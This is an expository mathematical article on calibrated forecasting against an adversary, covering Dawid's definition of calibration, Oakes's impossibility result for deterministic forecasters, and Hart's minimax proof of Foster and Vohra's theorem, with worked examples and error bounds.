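# Calibrated forecasting against an adversary: Foster and Vohra's randomised forecaster and Blackwell's approachability theorem

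## The forecasting game and how calibration is measured

A probability forecaster is calibrated when the announced probabilities match the frequencies of what then happens. For example, of all the days on which a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, about 30% turn out wet. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who makes partly random forecasts can be sure of achieving this without knowing anything about the weather. This holds even if an opponent who has studied the forecasting method chooses the weather to spoil the forecaster's record. One of the standard proofs uses the approachability theorem, published by the mathematician David Blackwell in 1956, which deals with repeated games whose payoffs are vectors instead of single numbers.

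According to Hart (2023), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, Foster and Vohra released their result as a technical report in 1991, but editors repeatedly rejected the paper, saying its claim could not be true. *Biometrika* published it in 1998.

Actual forecasters differ a good deal in how well calibrated they are. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on political and economic pundits between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave probabilities of 65% to rosy scenarios, of which 15% came about. By contrast, Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, reproduce the record of the website FiveThirtyEight, whose 107,962 forecasts of "10%" came true 9% of the time. They also explain why anyone who has to act on a forecast should want it calibrated. A traveller in a strange city can keep to their own rule of taking an umbrella whenever the forecast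 chance of rain is above 70%, without first learning what the local forecaster tends to mean by 70%.

### Dawid's definition

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gave the usual definition of calibration, for a long, ideally infinite, run of weather forecasts. For each value $\omega$, $p$ is the long-run proportion of rainy days among the days on which the forecast was close to $\omega$. Plotting $p$ against $\omega$ gives the forecaster's calibration curve, and the forecaster is well calibrated if the curve is the diagonal, $p = \omega$. The curve depends only on the forecasts and the weather that followed. Dawid counted it as an advantage that the definition needs no "true" probability of rain on a given day.

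Dawid also described the setting in which most later work takes place. The forecaster makes each forecast the day before the event, after seeing all the earlier weather and how the earlier forecasts fared. Dawid proved that in this setting a coherent Bayesian, meaning someone whose forecasts all derive from one probability distribution over everything that might happen, must assign probability one to being well calibrated. Despite this belief, the forecaster may turn out to be poorly calibrated if that distribution fits the actual weather badly.

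### The rules of the game

Foster and Vohra's theorem does without any assumed distribution of the weather. In its place stands a second player, the adversary, who decides each day whether it rains. The game lasts $T$ days, and Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, break each day $t$ into steps:

1. The forecaster settles on a set of chances for today's forecast, for instance "announce 0.25 with chance one third and 0.75 with chance two thirds".
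2. The adversary, who can see those chances, settles on today's weather, or on a probability of rain.
3. The forecaster draws the forecast $c_t$, and at the same moment the outcome $a_t$ becomes fixed: 1 for rain, 0 for dry.
4. Both players see $c_t$ and $a_t$, which join the history, and the next day begins.

Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, describe the two choices as simultaneous. The two descriptions are equivalent for a guarantee that has to hold against every adversary, because an adversary who knows the forecasting method and remembers the history can work out today's chances without being shown them. But the adversary must not see the draw itself before choosing the weather. If the forecaster does not randomise, or the adversary sees the result of the draw early, the adversary can keep the forecaster badly miscalibrated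 for ever.

The literature considers two kinds of adversary, both defined by Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*. An adaptive adversary may use all past forecasts and outcomes to choose each day's outcome. An oblivious adversary must fix the whole sequence of outcomes, perhaps at random, before the first day, so it cannot respond to the forecasts. An adaptive adversary may also choose to ignore the forecasts, so any guarantee against adaptive adversaries covers oblivious ones. A result showing that some amount of error is unavoidable is stronger if an oblivious adversary can force that error. In the abstract of Foster and Vohra's 1998 paper, "Nature" is oblivious because it picks a data sequence at the start of the game. Their 2011 proof makes the same assumption, though they note that the argument carries over when Nature may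 react.

### The grid

Dawid's definition is hard to apply if the forecaster never announces the same number twice, because each forecast is then used on only one day, and the frequency of rain on a single day is either 0 or 1. Dawid dealt with this by pooling forecasts that were close together. Later work more often restricts the forecaster to a finite list of probabilities fixed in advance, called the grid. Foster and Vohra consider this a mild restriction because many weather forecasters already give probabilities to one decimal place.

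Hart's grid divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $N$ equal pieces and uses their midpoints, $1/(2N), 3/(2N), \dots, (2N-1)/(2N)$. Every probability is within $1/(2N)$ of a grid entry. The more familiar grid $0, 1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$ has one more entry and the same maximum rounding error. With $N = 2$ the midpoints are 0.25 and 0.75, which is too coarse for real use but convenient for working examples by hand.

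Restricting forecasts to a grid can leave a calibration error that no policy removes. Suppose that it rains every day and the forecaster can announce only 0.25 or 0.75. The best policy is to announce 0.75 every day, which is always 0.25 below the actual frequency of rain. A finer grid shrinks this error, but no fixed midpoint grid eliminates it.

### Scoring a finite record

For each grid entry $d$, let $n(d)$ be the number of days, out of the first $T$, on which the forecast was $d$, and let $\bar a(d)$ be the frequency of rain on those days. The calibration error is the average distance between the two numbers $d$ and $\bar a(d)$, with each forecast weighted by how often the forecaster used it:

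$$K_T = \sum_d \frac{n(d)}{T}\,\bigl|\bar a(d) - d\bigr|.$$

A forecast that the forecaster never used has weight zero. Over ten days, a forecaster using the grid of 0.25 and 0.75 might announce 0.25 on six days, four of them rainy, and 0.75 on the other four days, all of them dry.

| Forecast $d$ | Days $n(d)$ | Rainy days | Frequency $\bar a(d)$ | Distance from $d$ | Contribution to $K$ | Contribution to squared version |
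|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.417 | 0.6 × 0.417 = 0.25 | 0.6 × 0.417² = 0.104 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.75² = 0.225 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | | | **0.55** | **0.329** |

This record is very badly calibrated, but it would pass a cruder check that only compared the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The ten forecasts average 0.45, and it rained on 0.4 of the days. The forecaster gave too low a probability of rain on one group of days and too high a probability on the other, and the two errors nearly cancel. The calibration error prevents this by taking the absolute value separately for each forecast probability before summing.

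It often helps to count days instead of averaging. Hart, and likewise Foster and Hart, define the gap at $d$ as the number of rainy days that occurred minus the number that the forecasts implied:

$$G(d) = n(d)\,\bigl(\bar a(d) - d\bigr).$$

In the ten-day record, six forecasts of 0.25 implied 1.5 rainy days, and it rained on four of those days, so the gap at 0.25 is $+2.5$. Four forecasts of 0.75 implied three rainy days, and it rained on none of them, so the gap at 0.75 is $-3$. The cumulative calibration error is the sum of the sizes of the gaps, here 5.5, and it always equals $T \cdot K_T$. Dagan and colleagues, and Dai and Fishelson, state their results as cumulative errors. Dividing by $T$ gives the average error, so a cumulative error that grows like $T^{2/3}$ is an average error that shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$.

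### The squared version

Many papers square the distances:

$$Q_T = \sum_d \frac{n(d)}{T}\,\bigl(\bar a(d) - d\bigr)^2.$$

For the ten-day record $Q$ is about 0.329. The two measures are tied together by a pair of inequalities that Hart gives in a footnote,

$$K_T^2 \le Q_T \le K_T,$$

and both take a line to prove. On the right, every distance $|\bar a(d) - d|$ lies between 0 and 1, and squaring such a number cannot make it larger. On the left, $K_T$ is a weighted average of the distances and $Q_T$ is the same weighted average of their squares; an average of squares is never below the square of the average, the difference being the variance. In the example, $K^2 = 0.3025$, and the missing 0.027 is the variance of the two distances 0.417 and 0.75 under the weights 0.6 and 0.4. If the distances had been equal, $K^2$ and $Q$ would have coincided.

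It follows that $K_T$ tends to zero exactly when $Q_T$ does, so either can be used to decide whether calibration is possible. The choice matters when measuring how fast the error shrinks, since a squared error of 0.01 guarantees only that $K_T$ is at most 0.1. Some papers use $K$ for the squared version.

The squared version descends from the Brier score, the average squared distance between each day's forecast and that day's outcome, which meteorologists have used since 1950. The Brier score is exactly the sum of $Q$ and a second term, refinement, which is the average variance of the weather among days sharing a forecast. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) traces this decomposition to papers from the 1960s and 1970s. The ten-day record has a Brier score of 0.4625, of which $Q$ accounts for 0.329 and refinement for the other 0.133. All of the refinement comes from the six days with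 forecast 0.25, because the four days with forecast 0.75 had identical weather.

### What it means to guarantee calibration

Because the forecaster draws at random, the calibration error after $T$ days is itself random, and a guarantee has to refer to its expected value. It also has to allow for the grid. A forecasting method is $\varepsilon$-calibrated, in Foster and Hart's formulation, if

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \Bigl(\sup\ \mathbb{E}[K_T]\Bigr) \le \varepsilon,$$

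where the supremum runs over everything the adversary might do. In words, for any margin above $\varepsilon$, however thin, there is a number of days after which the expected error stays within the margin, and that number is the same for all adversaries. The order of the two operations rules out a method that settles down eventually on each sequence of outcomes but can be made to wait arbitrarily long by a clever choice of sequence. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, who work with the squared version, put $\varepsilon^2$ on the right-hand side, which by the inequality $K^2 \le Q$ is enough for the definition above.

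Gupta and Ramdas use a slightly stricter condition. They subtract $\varepsilon$ from the calibration error, replace any negative result with zero, and require the expected value of the result to vanish. For example, a method whose error ends at 0 half the time and at $2\varepsilon$ the other half has an expected error of $\varepsilon$, so it passes the first definition. It fails the second because the result is 0 half the time and $\varepsilon$ the other half, which gives an expected value of $\varepsilon/2$.

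### Two calibrated forecasters on one sequence

Suppose the weather alternates between dry days (0) and wet days (1), giving the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. One forecaster has noticed the pattern and announces 0 before each dry day and 1 before each wet one. Every forecast is exactly right, so the calibration error is zero every day.

A second forecaster announces 0.5 every day, so all the days form one group. After an even number of days, it has rained on exactly half of them, and the error is again zero. After an odd number $T$ of days, it has rained on $(T-1)/2$ of them. The frequency of rain then differs from 0.5 by $1/(2T)$, which vanishes as $T$ grows, so both forecasters are calibrated.

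Foster and Vohra add a third forecaster, who announces 0.1 before dry days and 0.9 before wet ones. This forecaster's calibration error stays at 0.1 indefinitely, although these forecasts are more useful for planning than a constant 0.5. Dawid had already observed in 1982 that always quoting the long-run frequency of rain is enough to be calibrated, so a good calibration score does not prove skill. The constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated only if it rains on half the days in the long run, and an adversary can choose a different frequency.

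### Mixed strategies and the minimax theorem

The forecasting game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. The forecaster wants a small $K_T$ and the adversary a large one. The simplest game of this type is matching pennies. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal it. The first player wins a penny if the coins agree and loses one if they differ. A pure strategy is a definite choice of heads or tails. If either player had to reveal a pure strategy in advance, the other could win every time. A mixed strategy is a random choice among the pure strategies with stated probabilities. A player who chooses heads and tails with probability one half each can announce these probabilities and still break even on average, whatever the other player does.

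John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the same thing happens in every zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. Write $U(x,y)$ for the first player's expected payoff when the players use mixed strategies $x$ and $y$. The minimax theorem states that

$$\max_x \min_y U(x,y) = \min_y \max_x U(x,y).$$

On the left, the first player commits to a mixed strategy and the opponent replies to it, while on the right the opponent commits first. The order therefore doesn't matter when players can use mixed strategies. In matching pennies both sides equal 0, but if only pure strategies were allowed, the left side would be $-1$ and the right side $+1$.

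Hart restates the minimax theorem in a form that suits forecasting. If the first player has a reply that earns at least $v$ against each mixed strategy of the opponent, then the first player has a single mixed strategy that earns at least $v$ against all of them. This holds because the players may mix and have finitely many pure strategies. The inference is not valid in general, since every child has a mother but no one woman is the mother of all children. It can also fail in games with infinitely many pure strategies. If each player names a whole number and the higher number wins, the first player can almost always beat any given mixed strategy by naming a large enough number, but no single strategy does this against every opponent.

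With a finite grid and a fixed number of days, the forecasting game meets the finiteness condition. A pure strategy for the forecaster is a complete plan that assigns a grid entry to every possible history, and there are finitely many such plans. A mixed strategy, strictly speaking, is a lottery over whole plans, drawn once before the first day. Because both players remember everything that has happened, a 1953 theorem of Harold Kuhn lets the forecaster draw afresh each day instead, as in the rules above, without changing the probability of any course of play.

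## Why the forecast must be random and hidden

A forecaster who does not randomise follows a deterministic rule, so the same history always leads to the same forecast. A simple adversary defeats any such rule, even an elaborate one that learns from past errors. Each day the adversary works out the coming forecast, then makes it rain if the forecast is below 0.5 and keeps the day dry otherwise.

If the forecaster has used a forecast $d < 0.5$, it rained on every day with that forecast, so $\bar a(d) = 1$ and the distance between the two is $1 - d$, which is more than 0.5. If $d \ge 0.5$, all those days were dry, so $\bar a(d) = 0$ and the distance is $d$, which is at least 0.5. The calibration error $K_T$ is a weighted average of these distances, so $K_T \ge 0.5$ after any number of days, and the squared version $Q_T$ is at least 0.25. The forecaster does best by announcing 0.5 every day,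 in which case every day is dry and the error is exactly 0.5.

Learning from past outcomes does not help the forecaster. Dawid describes a forecaster who believes that it rains each day independently with the same unknown probability, and who initially considers all values of that probability equally likely. After $r$ rainy days out of $n$, this forecaster's probability of rain is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. Rounded to one decimal place, the forecasts fare as follows against the adversary.

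| Day | $(r+1)/(n+2)$ | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | dry |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.3 | rain |
| 3 | 2/4 | 0.5 | dry |
| 4 | 2/5 | 0.4 | rain |
| 5 | 3/6 | 0.5 | dry |
| 6 | 3/7 | 0.4 | rain |
| 7 | 4/8 | 0.5 | dry |
| 8 | 4/9 | 0.4 | rain |

The forecasts average 0.44, which is not far from the actual rain frequency of 0.5. But all four days with a forecast of 0.5 were dry, and it rained on every day with a lower forecast, so the calibration error is $(4 \times 0.5 + 0.7 + 3 \times 0.6)/8$, or about 0.56.

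Without rounding, the forecasts before rainy days would creep up towards 0.5, and Dawid's original definition, which pools forecasts that are close together, would eventually put all the days into one group. It rained on half of them, so the forecaster would pass. But Dawid's 1982 theorem also covers more demanding checks, which can use any set of days as long as the decision to include each day depends only on what was known before that day's weather. The days with a forecast below 0.5 are such a set, and it rained on all of them, so the forecaster would fail this check. Deterministic methods can meet some weaker requirements that pool nearby forecasts gradually.

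An adversary who knows a deterministic rule can write out the whole sequence of outcomes before the first day. The adversary computes the first forecast, chooses the first day's weather, feeds both back into the rule to get the second forecast, and continues in the same way. An oblivious adversary can therefore do as much harm as an adaptive one. For every deterministic rule, there is a fixed sequence of outcomes on which the error never falls below 0.5.

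That sequence is built to defeat one rule, and a different forecaster who had the list of outcomes would predict it perfectly. But every rule has many bad sequences. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot credits the statistician Mark Schervish with a 1985 proof that every forecasting system is uncalibrated on uncountably many of the sequences it might meet. Belot goes further and claims that the sequences on which a system is calibrated are rare in a topological sense. A set that is rare in this sense can still be probable, and a Bayesian forecaster can even give it probability one.

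### Oakes, Dawid and the confident Bayesian

Dawid's 1982 paper was about such a Bayesian. A coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run, and Dawid found this troubling because it leaves no proper way to respond to a bad record. Suppose it has rained on 60% of the days to which the forecaster gave a 40% chance of rain. The next time the forecaster arrives at 40%, the seemingly sensible correction to 60% would mean giving one event two probabilities on the same information, because the forecaster already knew the record. The only solution Dawid saw was a distribution that took its own track record into account and was calibrated whatever happened. He thought it "doubtful, although not impossible" that such a "self-calibrating" distribution existed.

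Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled the matter in a single page. Take any prior distribution, and let nature respond to each forecast $x$ by making it rain with probability

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x + \tfrac12 & \text{if } x \le \tfrac12, \\ 1 - x & \text{if } x > \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

The days with forecast $a$ behave like tosses of a coin that comes up "rain" with probability $f(a)$, so the frequency of rain on those days tends to $f(a)$. This differs from $a$ because no value of $x$ satisfies $f(x) = x$. For example, it rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 40% of the days with a 60% forecast. The prior is therefore miscalibrated against this nature, although Dawid's definition required calibration on all sequences.

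Oakes's construction does not force a large error. For example, a forecaster who always says 51% will see rain on 49% of days. Dawid replied in the same issue with a comment titled "The impossibility of inductive inference". It uses the adversary described at the start of this section, who does not randomise and keeps every forecast at least 0.5 away from the outcome. If a program produces the forecasts, a slightly longer program produces the weather against this adversary, so the weather is perfectly predictable, but not by the forecasting program.

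Later that year, *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) showed that two sequences of forecasts for the same outcomes must agree in the long run if both meet a sufficiently strict calibration criterion. Their common values can then serve as the correct probabilities for those outcomes. The criterion checks calibration on selections of days that a computable rule could make. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), Dawid explains that computability appealed to him mainly because it leaves only countably many checks. If each of countably many checks passes with probability one, then all of them pass together with probability one, but this can fail for uncountably many. On the sequence built to defeat a given program, the correct forecasts are 1 before rain and 0 before dry weather, but no program finds the correct forecasts for every computable sequence.

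This is consistent with the theorem that a Bayesian expects to be calibrated. Each day, Dawid's adversary picks the outcome to which the forecaster gave a probability of one half or less, so the forecaster's own distribution gives the whole run of $T$ days a probability of at most $2^{-T}$, which is below one in a million after 20 days. The Bayesian is certain that such weather will not go on for ever, but the adversary keeps producing it. Joseph Kadane had pointed out in a comment printed with Dawid's 1982 paper that coherence requires only that beliefs be consistent with one another. For example, someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent.

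In 1982 Dawid advised forecasters to treat their own distributions as tentatively as they would statistical software, and to change them when their forecasting record is poor. He admitted there was no guarantee that this would improve calibration. It cannot do so against the adversary if the forecaster's policy for making changes is deterministic and settled in advance. A deterministic rule that forecasts from past weather is equivalent to a prior, since multiplying its forecasts day by day gives a probability for every possible run of weather. *Complexity-Based Approach to Calibration with Checking Rules* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2011) can therefore cite Oakes's result about priors for the general statement that no deterministic strategy is calibrated.

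### What the adversary may know

Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin each day and announces 0.4 on heads and 0.6 on tails. An adversary who sees the coin before choosing the weather makes it rain after heads and keeps it dry after tails. Each forecast is then off by 0.6, so the calibration error is 0.6. The proof that $K_T \ge 0.5$ does not depend on how the forecasts are chosen, so randomising does not avoid this bound if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the weather.

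Things are different if the adversary knows that the coin is fair, and knows the two possible forecasts, but does not know how today's toss came out. The adversary has to choose one outcome to serve against both. Since the tosses split the days at random, in the long run it rains about equally often on the days with 0.4 and the days with 0.6, however cleverly the adversary responds to earlier tosses. If it rains on a fraction $q$ of all days, the calibration error is close to

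$$\tfrac12\,|q - 0.4| + \tfrac12\,|q - 0.6|,$$

which equals 0.1 for every $q$ between 0.4 and 0.6. Extra rain makes the forecast of 0.4 look worse and the forecast of 0.6 look better by the same amount. The adversary can still do serious harm by leaving that range, and constant rain brings the error up to 0.5. But then both forecasts are too low, the record shows it, and a forecaster free to change the odds can move to higher forecasts. Calibration against every adversary depends on finding a way to keep adjusting the odds that the adversary cannot exploit.

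An adversary who has a copy of the method and the full history is no more dangerous than one who is shown today's probabilities. An adversary who has the method but never sees the draws knows less, because the probabilities for day 50 generally depend on what the forecaster announced on days 1 to 49. The forecaster can stay calibrated against both. Past draws can safely become public because today's draw is a fresh one, but it must be unpredictable. If a computer generates the "random" numbers from a starting value that the adversary knows, the adversary can compute every draw in advance, and the method is deterministic again.

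Schervish had come close to this idea in 1985, in another comment on Oakes's article. Foster and Vohra quote his remark that the more different forecasts nature tries to discredit, "the more flexibility all forecasters have to try to look good". It is harder to make many forecasters look bad at once than to make one look bad. Schervish was writing about several forecasters facing the same weather, but a mixed strategy is like a crowd of deterministic forecasters from which one is picked at random. Each member is badly calibrated on some sequence, but the adversary must find a single sequence on which most of them are. The remark is only a hint, because some crowds make this easy. If no member ever forecasts above 0.6, constant rain makes them all badly calibrated.

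### The theorem and its reception

Foster and Vohra proved that a well-chosen crowd cannot be ruined. In the form they gave in 2011, there exists a randomised forecasting rule $F$ such that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every sequence of outcomes $s$,

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \Pr\bigl(Q_T(F, s) < \varepsilon\bigr) > 1 - \varepsilon.$$

Here $Q_T(F,s)$ is the squared calibration error of the rule $F$ on the sequence $s$. Since $K_T^2 \le Q_T$, the unsquared error $K_T$ also becomes small. Each outcome in $s$ may depend on all earlier draws and outcomes, so the statement covers adaptive adversaries. The rule comes before $\varepsilon$ in the statement, so the same rule must work for every $\varepsilon$. It must therefore use finer grids over time, because a fixed grid leaves some rounding error. The 2011 proof fixes the grid and the number of days in advance, which gives a suitable rule for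 each $\varepsilon$ separately.

They describe this as a slightly weaker version of their 1998 result, in which the rule is "almost surely" calibrated on every sequence. The 2011 result allows the error to rise again occasionally, as long as a rise on any given day becomes less and less likely as time goes on. Under the 1998 result, the error shrinks to zero and stays small with probability one.

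In both versions the probability refers only to the forecaster's coin tosses. In Dawid's theorem about the Bayesian, "with probability one" refers to the forecaster's opinion of the weather. An adversary who controls the weather can make that opinion worthless, but has no control over the coin. In the example with 0.4 and 0.6, for any given weather, one series of tosses puts 0.4 before every rainy day and 0.6 before every dry one. Its chance over $T$ days is $2^{-T}$, the same number as in the Bayesian's case, but here it is the real frequency with which a fair coin would produce that series.

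For each sequence, the rule succeeds with probability one, but no set of tosses makes it succeed on all sequences. If the forecaster made all the tosses before the first day, the rule would become deterministic, and some sequence would defeat it. That sequence depends on the tosses, so an adversary who cannot see them in advance does not know which sequence to choose. Oakes's theorem is therefore consistent with Foster and Vohra's.

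To a reader who overlooked the word "randomised", Oakes's article would have looked like a one-page refutation of Foster and Vohra's theorem. Hart does not report in detail why editors thought the result impossible, but many of the rejections came from editors who had not sent the paper to referees. Lecture slides by Hart (2015) date the theorem to 1994 instead of 1991.

The result was in use before it appeared in print. Hart supplied a short proof from the minimax theorem at a lecture Foster gave in Jerusalem in 1995, and Foster and Vohra included it in their paper under Hart's name. In 1997 they published an application to game theory, showing that players who use calibrated forecasts of one another's moves approach correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by departing from a shared pattern of play. When *Biometrika* later printed the theorem, Foster and Vohra wrote in the abstract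 that Nature wins if the forecaster may not randomise and that the forecaster wins otherwise.

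## The minimax proof: a forecaster who could know the adversary's strategy

Hart's short 1995 proof starts from an easier game. Suppose the adversary had to reveal a mixed strategy before the first day by listing the probability of rain after every possible history. Each morning the forecaster could look up that day's probability and announce the nearest grid value. This should be enough for calibration, even though the adversary's random choice, which determines whether it rains, is still to come. Hart illustrates this with a grid of multiples of 10%. The forecaster announces 70% on days when the true probability is between 65% and 75%. Over many such days, chance should typically move the frequency of rain at most five percentage points outside that range, so it would fall between 60% and 80%.

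In the actual game, the forecaster doesn't know the adversary's strategy. The minimax theorem, in the form given in the first section, implies that a randomised forecaster can do as well without knowing it. Hart wrote up the argument only in August 2018. His write-up also answers a question from the game theorist Jérôme Renault about how the calibration error depends on the number of days.

### Swapping "for every" and "there is"

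The proof passes from the first of these statements to the second:

- For every mixed strategy of the adversary, there is a strategy of the forecaster that keeps the expected calibration error at or below $1/N$.
- There is a mixed strategy of the forecaster that keeps the expected calibration error at or below $1/N$ against every strategy of the adversary.

To apply the minimax theorem, let the forecaster's payoff $U(x,y)$ be minus the expected calibration error when the forecaster plays $x$ and the adversary plays $y$. By the first statement, $\max_x U(x,y) \ge -1/N$ for each $y$, so $\min_y \max_x U(x,y) \ge -1/N$. By von Neumann's theorem, $\max_x \min_y U(x,y)$ has the same value. A strategy $x$ that attains this maximum is the one required in the second statement.

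The argument can also be made by contradiction. If no single strategy of the forecaster worked against every adversary, the adversary would have a mixed strategy that beat every forecaster, even if the adversary published it. But Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster could use the published strategy to make the forecasts.

The swap fails in this game if the players may not randomise. For every fixed sequence of weather, some deterministic plan gets each day right, up to the rounding error of the grid, but every deterministic plan has some sequence that defeats it. The first statement therefore has to hold against the adversary's mixed strategies as well as fixed sequences, even though the forecaster cannot hope to get each day right against a mixed strategy.

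The forecaster in the easier game never randomises, because it only rounds a known probability. The strategy in the second statement must be random, and all of its randomness comes from the minimax theorem.

### How many days the forecaster needs

To prove the first statement, write $p_t$ for the probability of rain on day $t$ under the adversary's strategy, given everything that has happened so far. The forecaster rounds $p_t$ to the nearest entry $c_t$ of the midpoint grid with $N$ entries, so the two differ by at most $1/(2N)$. Two things can now separate the forecasts from the frequencies of rain: the rounding, and luck in the weather. Hart isolates the luck by scoring the record against the unrounded probabilities:

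$$\widetilde G(d) = \sum_{t:\,c_t = d} (a_t - p_t), \qquad \widetilde K_T = \frac1T \sum_d \bigl|\widetilde G(d)\bigr|.$$

The ordinary gap $G(d)$ is the same sum with $c_t$ in place of $p_t$. Each day contributes at most $1/(2N)$ to the difference between the two gaps, so $K_T$ and $\widetilde K_T$ differ by at most $1/(2N)$.

The day's surprise is $a_t - p_t$. When the probability of rain is 0.7, the surprise is $+0.3$ if it rains and $-0.7$ if it stays dry, so its mean is zero. Its variance is $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is at most $1/4$.

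Surprises on different days are uncorrelated, even if the adversary adapts to everything that happens. By day $t$ an earlier surprise is a known number, and whatever that number is, today's surprise still has an expected value of zero. The product of the two therefore has an expected value of zero as well. Sorting the days by forecast does no harm, because the history already determines $c_t$ before today's weather. So when we square $\widetilde G(d)$ and take the expected value, all the products of different days drop out, and each day with forecast $d$ contributes at most $1/4$:

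$$\mathbb E\bigl[\widetilde G(d)^2\bigr] \le \tfrac14\,\mathbb E[n(d)].$$

Hart credits this inequality to the mathematician Benjy Weiss. The expected absolute value of a random quantity is at most the square root of its expected square, so $\mathbb E|\widetilde G(d)| \le \tfrac12\sqrt{\mathbb E[n(d)]}$. For a forecast used on 100 days, the expected discrepancy due to luck is at most five rainy days.

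It remains to add up the grid entries. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a sum of $N$ square roots is at most the square root of $N$ times the sum of the numbers under them. The counts $n(d)$ add up to $T$, so

$$\mathbb E[\widetilde K_T] \le \frac{1}{2T}\sum_d \sqrt{\mathbb E[n(d)]} \le \frac{1}{2T}\sqrt{N\,T} = \frac12\sqrt{\frac NT}.$$

The second inequality is an equality when the forecaster uses every grid entry equally often. This is the worst case, since luck has less chance to even out in many small groups of days than in a few large ones. Adding the rounding error back gives

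$$\mathbb E[K_T] \le \frac{1}{2N} + \frac12\sqrt{\frac NT}.$$

After $T = N^3$ days the second term has fallen to $1/(2N)$, the same as the first, so the expected error is at most $1/N$. This proves the first statement for every $T \ge N^3$, and the second then follows from the minimax theorem.

For $N = 10$, the grid is $0.05, 0.15, \ldots, 0.95$, and the proof requires 1,000 days. If the forecaster uses each of the ten forecasts on 100 days, chance adds an expected error of at most five rainy days per forecast, or 50 in all, which is 0.05 of the 1,000 days. Rounding adds at most another 0.05, so the total expected error is at most 0.1.

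Fewer days suffice, because the variance of the weather is well below $1/4$ when rain is very likely or very unlikely. The forecast 0.05 covers true probabilities from 0 to 0.1, for which the variance is at most 0.09. The largest variances for the first five grid entries are 0.09, 0.16, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.25, and the other five entries have the same values in reverse order. The average is 0.19 instead of 0.25, which reduces the requirement from 1,000 days to 760. Hart's general formula for the number of days is $\tfrac23N^3 + N^2 - \tfrac23N$, so the saving approaches one third as the grid gets finer.

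The familiar grid 0, 0.1, …, 1 has eleven entries, which raises the number of days the same proof needs to 1,100. Skipping the Cauchy–Schwarz step and allowing for every forecast being used on all $T$ days would give $N^4$, or 10,000 days with $N = 10$. For a forecaster who rounds known probabilities, though, no proof can improve on $N^3$ by more than a constant factor. Hart considers an adversary who picks each day's probability of rain uniformly between 0 and 1. Each forecast is then used on about $T/N$ days, and it takes on the order of $N^2$ days for the random error in one forecast's group to fall to $1/N$.

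### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

With a fixed number of days, the forecaster has to choose how fine to make the grid. A finer grid reduces the rounding error but splits the days into smaller groups, in which chance has a larger effect. For $T = 1{,}000$ the bound above gives the following.

| Grid entries $N$ | Rounding, $1/(2N)$ | Luck, $\tfrac12\sqrt{N/T}$ | Bound on $\mathbb E[K_T]$ | Cumulative error |
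|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.022 | 0.272 | 272 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.035 | 0.135 | 135 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 100 |
| 16 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.094 | 94 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.112 | 0.122 | 122 |

Multiplying the bound by $T$ gives a cumulative calibration error of at most

$$\frac{T}{2N} + \frac12\sqrt{NT}.$$

If $N$ is about $T^{1/3}$, each term is about $\tfrac12T^{2/3}$ and the total is about $T^{2/3}$. The exact minimum, at $N = (4T)^{1/3}$, is between 5% and 6% lower but has the same exponent. A much coarser or finer grid makes one of the two terms grow faster than $T^{2/3}$.

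The same balance appears in other proofs. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, describes it for a method based on Blackwell's approachability theorem, where a grid of size $m$ gives one error of order $\sqrt{mT}$ and another of order $T/m$. Researchers have since lowered the exponent to slightly below $2/3$, and Dai and Fishelson note that the proofs of these improvements also start with a forecaster who knows $p_t$ and then apply the minimax theorem.

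### From one finite game to an endless one

Hart's proof yields a separate strategy for each grid and each number of days, because the minimax theorem requires a finite game. None of these strategies brings the error to zero. Foster and Hart mention the traditional remedy of restarting the method from time to time with new settings.

For example, the forecaster can play a game of one day with $N = 1$, then 8 days with $N = 2$, 27 days with $N = 3$, and so on. The game with grid size $N$ adds at most $N^3 \times 1/N = N^2$ to the expected cumulative error. These bounds can be added even when games share a forecast, because the combined gap at that forecast is at most the sum of the separate gaps. The first ten games last 3,025 days and contribute at most 385, an average error of at most about 0.127 per day. The average tends to zero as more games are played. An unfinished game has little effect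 on the average, since it lasts at most $N^3$ days and follows about $N^4/4$ days of finished games.

The bound on the expected error also limits the probability of a bad record. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a nonnegative quantity reaches $\varepsilon$ is at most its expected value divided by $\varepsilon$. The squared error $Q_T$ never exceeds $K_T$, so its expected value is also at most $1/N$. With $N = 101$, the chance that $Q_T$ reaches 0.1 is therefore below 0.1. The proof needs $101^3$ days, a little over a million, to guarantee this.

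### A proof without a forecasting rule

Hart remarks that the proof shows only that a calibrated strategy exists. The only forecasting rule it describes is to round $p_t$, which the forecaster in the real game does not know. Guessing $p_t$ from past weather and rounding the guess does not work, because that rule is deterministic and the adversary can defeat it.

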